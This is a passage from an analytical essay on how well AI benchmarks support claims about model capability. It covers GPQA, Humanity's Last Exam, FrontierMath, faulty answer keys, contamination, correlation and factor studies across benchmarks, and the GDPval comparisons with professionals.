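Validity theory supports this reply when the tested task is the one somebody wants done. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the behaviour tested in a work sample "may be an end in itself". Salaudeen and colleagues similarly regard construct validity as trivially satisfied when a tester measures exactly what the claim is about. The tester still has to check that the tasks cover everything in the claim and that the results hold in the conditions where people will use the model.

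The reply succeeds for the test-item claim. If the model answered 190 of the 200 questions correctly under fair conditions, that remains true however it arrived at the answers. But the people who wrote the test already had those answers, so a correct answer is valuable mostly for what it suggests about other questions, which the reply does not cover. A new proof of an open problem, however, is valuable in itself, and mathematicians can check it without knowing who wrote it.

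For the work-product claim, the reply holds for each piece of work that someone has checked. If a contract lawyer reads 20 of a model's memos and finds 19 sound, the model has done the work for those 19. But the 20 memos are a good basis for predicting whether the 21st will be sound only if they were a fair sample of the firm's work. Establishing that work was done "correctly" also takes labour. In simple cases, someone can test a program by running it, but a memo can be fluent and wrong. If another lawyer needs several hours to check the memo, the model has done only part of the job.

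The reply fails for the role claim because a role includes situations nobody has foreseen and tasks nobody has yet noticed, so no list of tasks can fully capture it. A long record of good work in varied conditions could still support the claim, much as it does for a human employee.

### What benchmark makers check

Makers of academic benchmarks often leave out much of the evidence that Kane's procedure requires. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that each introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The papers were published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and automatic screening by a language model reduced an initial 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure,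 where its items came from, how it was scored, and how its makers defended their conclusions.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Item sampling was often weak too. In 12.3% of cases, the makers used only readily available datasets, a practice known as convenience sampling. In another 27.0%, they did so in part, although the review later gives 27.0% as the total for convenience sampling. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others may not be able to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance.

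About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For most of the rest, even a perfect score would not show how well a model does the work outside the test.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
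2. Measure only that, for example by checking whether a strict answer format is causing some of the errors.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any data reused from older benchmarks or exams.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from a lack of the ability in question or from something else.
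8. Justify the benchmark as a measure of that ability.

They illustrate the third recommendation with the mathematics competition AIME. Competitors can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

One main reviewer assessed each paper in the review, and when a second reviewer independently assessed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends before OpenAI published GDPval. It describes common practice among academic researchers and can't show whether any particular benchmark in a launch announcement is sound.

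Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems. Its makers wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and tested models over several runs. However, models did significantly worse when other researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, probably because contamination had raised the original scores. GSM8K's makers also presented it as useful for studying "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues are more cautious about that use, because the problems test a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the makers didn't explain how success on them relates to logical reasoning more broadly.

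## Tests with a fixed right answer

Scores on tests with one accepted answer per question are the most direct evidence for the test-item claim. They support it only when compared with human scores, and the conclusion can depend on which people were tested.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's claim in 2023 that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam depends heavily on the comparison group. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 falls near the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. However, many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, and these repeat takers score well below the usual candidate. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez compared the same score with those of other groups.

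| Comparison group | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The people who passed are the closest of these groups to working lawyers. Compared with them, GPT-4 was average overall and weak on the essays, where candidates have to find the legal issues in a set of facts and write about them. Martínez also doubted the essay marks because he found problems with how graders had awarded them. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these percentiles are out of date, but they show that the same answers can place a model in the top tenth or in the middle, depending on which group it is compared with.

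### GPQA Diamond

GPQA, the "Google-proof" science test, has a better human comparison than most benchmarks. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how David Rein and colleagues built it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Other people who held or were studying for PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later identified. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the web freely. The gap between the two groups is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge.

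Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original checkers can't serve as a baseline for this subset because they scored 100% on it by definition. The 65% figure applies only to the full set, though Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, reports it for Diamond.

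A fair comparison on Diamond needs experts who played no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited some in 2024 when it released o1. According to an article quoted by Human Progress, they scored just under 70%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's score as 77.3% with one attempt per question. That average was raised by physics, where o1 scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. The announcement describes the recruits only as experts with PhDs, so readers can't tell how long they had or whether they answered questions outside their own subjects. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

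GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% in its own tests. Both scores are more than 25 percentage points above the scores of the people OpenAI recruited. This supports the claim that the best models answer such questions more accurately than people with PhDs, although the human scores come from a single group that was described in little detail.

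GPQA can no longer separate the leading models. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 93.7%, by four or five questions, and Epoch AI has put the standard error of its own GPQA results at about 2–3%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived GPQA. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May and argued that the usual design for such tests, with text-only questions that experts can answer within hours and programs can mark, no longer works. Changing one of these features can still produce a hard test. Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, though people seemed able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

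### Humanity's Last Exam and adversarial filtering

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace academic tests on which models already scored above 90%. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. A $500,000 prize pool and the chance of co-authorship helped attract them. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions and tried to remove any question that a web search would easily answer.

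They also used adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. It worked as follows:

1. A contributor wrote a question, its answer and a detailed solution.
2. A program put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and to two further models if it contained no image.
3. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.
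4. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve the surviving questions, and the organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set.

The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models to human review.

Such a filter ensures a low first score. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and a model can answer 600 of them. The filter removes those 600, so the model scores zero on the remaining 400. An expert who could also answer 600 of the original questions might get 300 of the remaining 400 right, or none, and only testing the expert would show how many. The model's zero therefore reflects how the organisers chose the questions and doesn't measure how far the model is from an expert.

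The filtered models score slightly above zero because a model may later solve a question it failed during filtering. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. o3-mini scored highest, at 13.4%, but it had not been part of the filter and took only the text questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design" and warned that small changes near zero were weak evidence of progress. They also said the scores showed a significant gap between models and human experts, which the scores alone can't establish. The models were usually confident in their wrong answers at launch, and this result is more informative because filtering for difficulty doesn't force a model to be overconfident.

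Phan and colleagues do not report how any group of people scored on the exam. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, puts the average for human experts above 90%. That is hard to believe, because expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the published answers, and no individual is an expert in a hundred subjects. The contributors collectively know the answers because they wrote the questions, which is true of any exam.

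Scores have since risen a long way. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3% in January 2026. In OpenAI's September table, where the models could use tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. The tools make these figures hard to compare with the launch scores, but current models can clearly answer many questions that earlier models could not. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but not the ability to do research independently. Even the claim about closed-ended questions needs a human comparison. For example, showing that a model is at expert level in ecology would require giving ecologists the ecology questions.

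### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it for Epoch AI in *FrontierMath* after working with more than 60 mathematicians. They estimated that a typical problem would take a specialist hours or even days. Each answer is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check. Reviewers looked for problems solvable by a shortcut, and the chance of guessing correctly was supposed to be below 1%.

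Epoch later added a harder set called Tier 4. A mathematician who wrote problems for it explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the problems had to be ones a professional would work on or give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the problem. This spares Epoch the slow work of checking proofs, but it restricts the mathematics the set can cover, because mathematicians often want to know whether a general statement is true and why, which they can seldom learn from a single number.

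When FrontierMath launched, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of its problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had reached 24.83% by September 2025. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google system solved 23 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch ran that test, and the system's developers didn't see the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected Tier 4. That set has 41 private problems, so Astra evidently solved 40.

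Astra's score shows that a model can find exact answers to problems that mathematicians designed to take a professional hours or days. There is no human score on the same 41 problems, and mathematicians would presumably do much better in their own fields than outside them. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model could prove it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* raises the possibility that models reach answers through pattern-matching or other shortcuts. For instance, a model might calculate several small cases by computer, spot a pattern and extend it. Mathematicians do this too, but they wouldn't normally consider the problem solved without a proof.

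### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on the first step in Kane's chain, from answers to a score, and the errors at this step have been large. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In June 2026, its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12, including 7 from Tier 4. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary, scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The old benchmark therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how many problems they could solve.

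Phan and colleagues, who organised Humanity's Last Exam, knew that some answers would be disputed. They didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the launch, they offered rewards for finding errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. FutureHouse reported 29% for chemistry and biology, partly because the two groups counted disagreement differently. Phan and colleagues defend their lower figure because a second reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

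In physics, experts who re-marked the exam found even more serious problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that correcting the evaluation raised the average score over four attempts from 47.28% to 78.66% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 47.03% to 75.65% for Claude Fable 5, both with tools. Most of the errors the experts identified were in the benchmark. They also examined 152 cases from three other physics benchmarks and blamed the models for only four. Such corrections can raise scores too much if auditors check only answers that were marked wrong, because they miss errors in the key that gave a model undeserved marks.

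Adversarial filtering, which removes questions that models answer correctly, makes faulty keys more common. For example, 30 of 1,000 submitted questions might have the wrong answer in the key. If a model answers 90% of the 970 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 873 and leaves 97. It removes none of the 30 faulty questions if the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key. Faulty questions then make up nearly a quarter of the test, up from 3%, unless human reviewers catch them. This share grows as the models used in the filter improve.

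*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar concentration of errors in medical exam questions without such a filter. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the answer keys for 612 questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude rejected. All twelve models tested had missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of those, at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the one in the key, and both reviewers found fault with the key for 59 of the 94. Removing every flagged question raised each model's score by only two to three points. The audit relied entirely on AI models, which may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so doctors would need to confirm its findings.

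Coding benchmarks have a comparable weakness. In SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro, a model has to repair or extend real software, and automatic tests serve as the answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

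OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to the news site NeuronFeed, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the files, and five experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task the agents flagged. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and judged that 9.4% of tasks had tests that checked too little, against 4.1% for the agents. Over eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because weak tests accepted incomplete work. Faulty tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

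### What contamination can explain

A model can also match a correct answer key because the answers were in its training data. A developer can search that data for passages that match the test. Outsiders rarely have access to it, but they can give a model the beginning of a question and check whether it continues word for word, or leave out a fact needed for the solution and check whether it answers anyway. These checks can miss questions that appeared in the training data as paraphrases or translations. Evaluators can also write similar new questions and compare the scores, as researchers did with the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. A much lower score on the new questions suggests contamination if they are no harder than the originals. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for a similar purpose.

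OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. The evidence on FrontierMath is less direct. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of its questions, and at launch had access to all the solutions except 50 that Epoch planned to withhold. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI kept to it. But OpenAI's access can't explain why models from other companies do well. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems (87.8%) on the corrected Tier 4, only four fewer than Astra.

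Riemer and Peter object more broadly that developers train their models for the leaderboard, and that higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam show only that the models have become better at the kinds of questions it contains. Ruling out contamination doesn't answer this objection, because models could improve at those kinds of questions without having seen any of them in advance. Results on problems that nobody had solved are more helpful, because no developer could have trained a model on the solutions.

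Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can do such work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests how often models succeed, using 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a leading journal. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

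Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access. Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses, Astra resolved three more. It was reliable on some problems, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts, but it succeeded only once in three tries on two others. Epoch's 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

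Contamination can't explain Astra's solutions. Nobody knew a solution to any of the conjectures in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that no tested model has a published knowledge cutoff later than June. Astra could still draw on methods it had learned in training, but mathematicians also rely on methods they have learned. The solutions are also good evidence that, at least in mathematics, models have learned more than how to pass exams.

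The Erdős problems are much harder than those in Tier 4, and writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous task in itself, so the fall from 97.6% to 3% doesn't mean that contamination inflated the Tier 4 score. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in a later Lean version. Human mathematicians had not solved any of the 68 problems and might do no better than Astra with 72 hours for each, so the 3% score doesn't place Astra below them. But the problems leave out part of a mathematician's job, because Bloom had already decided which questions were worth answering, and each model received a precise statement with a definite test of success.

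By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions may enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI can correct for this by comparing models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended, but each new solution leaves fewer conjectures to compare them on.

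## What correlations across benchmarks show

Developers usually launch a model with scores on many benchmarks, labelled as tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and so on. If the benchmarks all measure much the same thing, high scores on them are closer to one piece of evidence repeated than to evidence of several abilities. Researchers can investigate this by giving many models the same tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

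### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability. It has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of different abilities. For example, models that do well on a new test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on older mathematics tests. If the models rank in the same order on legal questions too, the scores are no evidence that the new test measures mathematics in particular.

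Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four groups: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven aspects of safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings mostly reflected whether models followed the answer format.

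They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. This compares only the order in which two benchmarks rank the models, and is −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. On average, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label. For instance, a reasoning benchmark correlated with a knowledge benchmark about as strongly as with another reasoning benchmark. Summarisation benchmarks were the only exception. The result was the same for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

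### One ability or two

A benchmark's total score hides which questions a model got right. To use that information as well, Desai and colleagues turned to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the test taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

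This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and every question in both subjects has a difficulty of 1. The formula gives it a 73% chance of answering each mathematics question correctly and a 27% chance for each law question. Fitting a single ability to both subjects would give a value of about 1 and predict a 50% chance on every question, which is too low for mathematics and too high for law. If the model were equally able in both subjects, a single ability would predict its results as well as two separate ones.

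Desai and colleagues made this comparison for pairs of benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest, first with one ability per model and then with two. They measured how well each version predicted the hidden answers by its AUC, which is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

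Adding a second ability raised AUC by only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. This was less than the 0.016 gain for two reasoning benchmarks, which should need only one ability. The method can detect clear differences, since the gain was 0.062 when Desai and colleagues paired refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models wrongly turn down harmless requests.

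Correlations can also reveal that a test is mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

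The way a benchmark is scored also affects how it ranks models. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, short answers that had to match a key, and free responses graded by another model. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models similarly, and a shared format predicted this about twice as strongly as a shared label did. However, all the model-graded benchmarks in the study test refusal or over-refusal, so it is hard to separate the effect of format from that of subject. A multiple-choice refusal test gives clearer evidence of a format effect, because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests.

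### Size and release date

A strong correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. The AI models that Desai and colleagues tested also vary widely in size, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Knowledge and reasoning could be separate abilities that both improve as developers build larger and better-trained models.

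Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks. These included detecting sarcasm, working out dates and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains only some of the agreement.

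Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This factor also tracked the models' size. Kearns concluded that the analysis had mistaken size for a general ability, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" to correct the mistake:

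B′ = L(w log n) + E

Here n is a model's number of parameters, and w sets how strongly size affects each of several hidden abilities. L sets how much each task depends on each ability. E is an error term that covers quirks such as a confusingly worded task and allows models of the same size to differ. B′ is the table of scores, converted so that the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. Size therefore partly determines abilities, which partly determine scores.

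This model produced three large factors instead of the dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns interpreted the first as mainly simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and common-sense judgement, and the third as keeping track of things over several steps. The third appeared mostly in the largest models.

The results don't justify Kearns's description of the general factor as "illusory". A version that included the S-shaped curve but not model size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, not the information about size, must have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that reward simpler explanations but made the other measures of fit slightly worse. The structured model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16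 against 1.47), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Even if the general factor tracks size, it may still be a real ability, since greater size may make models more capable in general and so better at most tasks.

Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for release date instead. Zhu collected scores from Artificial Analysis in July 2026 for the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks in the study. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and no pair correlated negatively. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, or 59.6% after adjusting for release date, but the sample was too small to rule out that the adjustment made no difference. Zhu also notes that newer models really are better in many ways, so adjusting for release date also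 removes real progress.

The number of abilities found also depends on which tests researchers include and how they decide how many factors to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor behind ten benchmarks, but its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is not fully independent of Zhu's result. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found several distinct skills. According to Zhu, it found eight, using 44 benchmarks and a looser rule for keeping factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors for only eight safety benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creativity, found a factor across 83 models that remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A single general factor may therefore partly reflect how similar the usual capability benchmarks are.

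### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even if models have several abilities, a single number may still be a useful summary. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula resembles the one for a single question, but it predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark:

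score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as before. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

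The zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI rescales them for its index. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and about 126 for GPT-4. The step from GPT-5 to Astra was about 70% as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. None of these values corresponds to a human expert, because the scale is based only on the scores of AI models.

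The formula fits the existing scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But those scores helped set the scale, so this shows how well one number summarises them, not how well it would predict new ones.

Ho and colleagues also compared their combined capability estimates with time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

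Zhu left out each of four benchmarks in turn and tried to predict models' scores on it from the other eleven. The four were GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work products, and three others that involve paid work or the use of tools. For each one, a simple average of the other eleven accounted for about 77% of the variation in scores. Three factors did slightly better, at 81%, but did worse than the average with prediction methods based on decision trees. These results are good evidence that models that score well on other benchmarks also tend to score well on this kind of work. They don't show that exams alone would predict these scores, because the eleven always included the other three work-related benchmarks.

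One number captures most of the differences between models on current benchmarks, and a model's score on one test is a useful guide to how it will rank on another. The models may still have more than one ability. But because the scores are correlated, high scores on five benchmarks with different labels are much weaker evidence of broad competence than five independent results would be.

### How a high average can hide a weakness

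A model can rank near the top overall and still be poor at something, because its other results make up for it. Ho and colleagues found such uneven results, which differed between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who used nearly the same data and found that the largest pattern after general capability was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. He called this "Claudiness".

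These studies can find such a weakness only if their data include a test that exposes it, and the data include almost no open-ended work. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that required human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Kearns used only multiple-choice tasks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks often lack realism and are far from covering the full range of economically useful tasks. Zhu's four work-related benchmarks come closer, but Zhu leaves open whether scores on them predict performance on real professional tasks.

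Correlations can also miss a weakness that all models share, because they measure how scores vary together, not how high the scores are. For example, five models might score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a law exam. If a second test asked them to find what is wrong with a deal when a client says only that it "feels wrong", they might succeed 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the time, respectively. The correlation between the two tests would be a perfect 1, even though the model with 90% on the exam would fail three clients out of four.

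## AI work products compared with those of professionals

Evaluators can test whether a model's work is good enough for a client, which correlations between benchmarks can't show, by giving the model a job that a professional has already done and having somebody competent compare the results. Two benchmarks built this way have produced very different scores. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 4% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

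### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay.

Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. Brand and Burnham give the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote as a spreadsheet. The model receives the prices but has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

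At least three people reviewed each task, and one of them had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete it with the information provided. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes the work of finding out what a request left out. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

For the main results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each model attempted every task three times. Three experts from the occupation then compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable, without being told which was which, and explained their choices. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

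The graders could sometimes guess which file came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders also disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two matching verdicts as full agreement, a tie and a win or loss as half agreement, and opposite verdicts as none. The graders' agreement averaged 71%. Two people picking at random between win, tie and loss would average 56%.

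Averaging over many comparisons evens out individual disagreements, but it doesn't remove a preference that most graders share. Appearance seems to have mattered a good deal. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall. It was the strongest model on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with changes that included telling it to inspect its files for formatting errors. Clients care about appearance too, but a grader can spot a badly laid-out slide more easily than a wrong figure.

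Claude Opus 4.1's win-or-tie rate against professionals on GDPval was 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, and a 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues gives about the same figure for the top model. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own adaptation of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. In February, GDPval-AA used an AI judge to compare models only with each other, so it could not produce a win-or-tie rate against professionals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of GDPval-AA, which means that Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra also took far fewer turns per task (24 against 45), which may explain part of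 its lower score.

### What a 50% win rate means

The threshold for parity with experts on the conference poster is 50%, which is too low if ties count in the model's favour. If two accountants are equally good and graders call 20% of their comparisons a tie, each wins 40% of the time and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. In general, the win-or-tie rate for equals is 50% plus half the tie rate. GPT-5.2 Pro tied 14% of its comparisons, which puts parity at 57%. It won another 60%, so its win-or-tie rate was 74%, well above parity. Graders preferred the professional's work in the remaining 26%.

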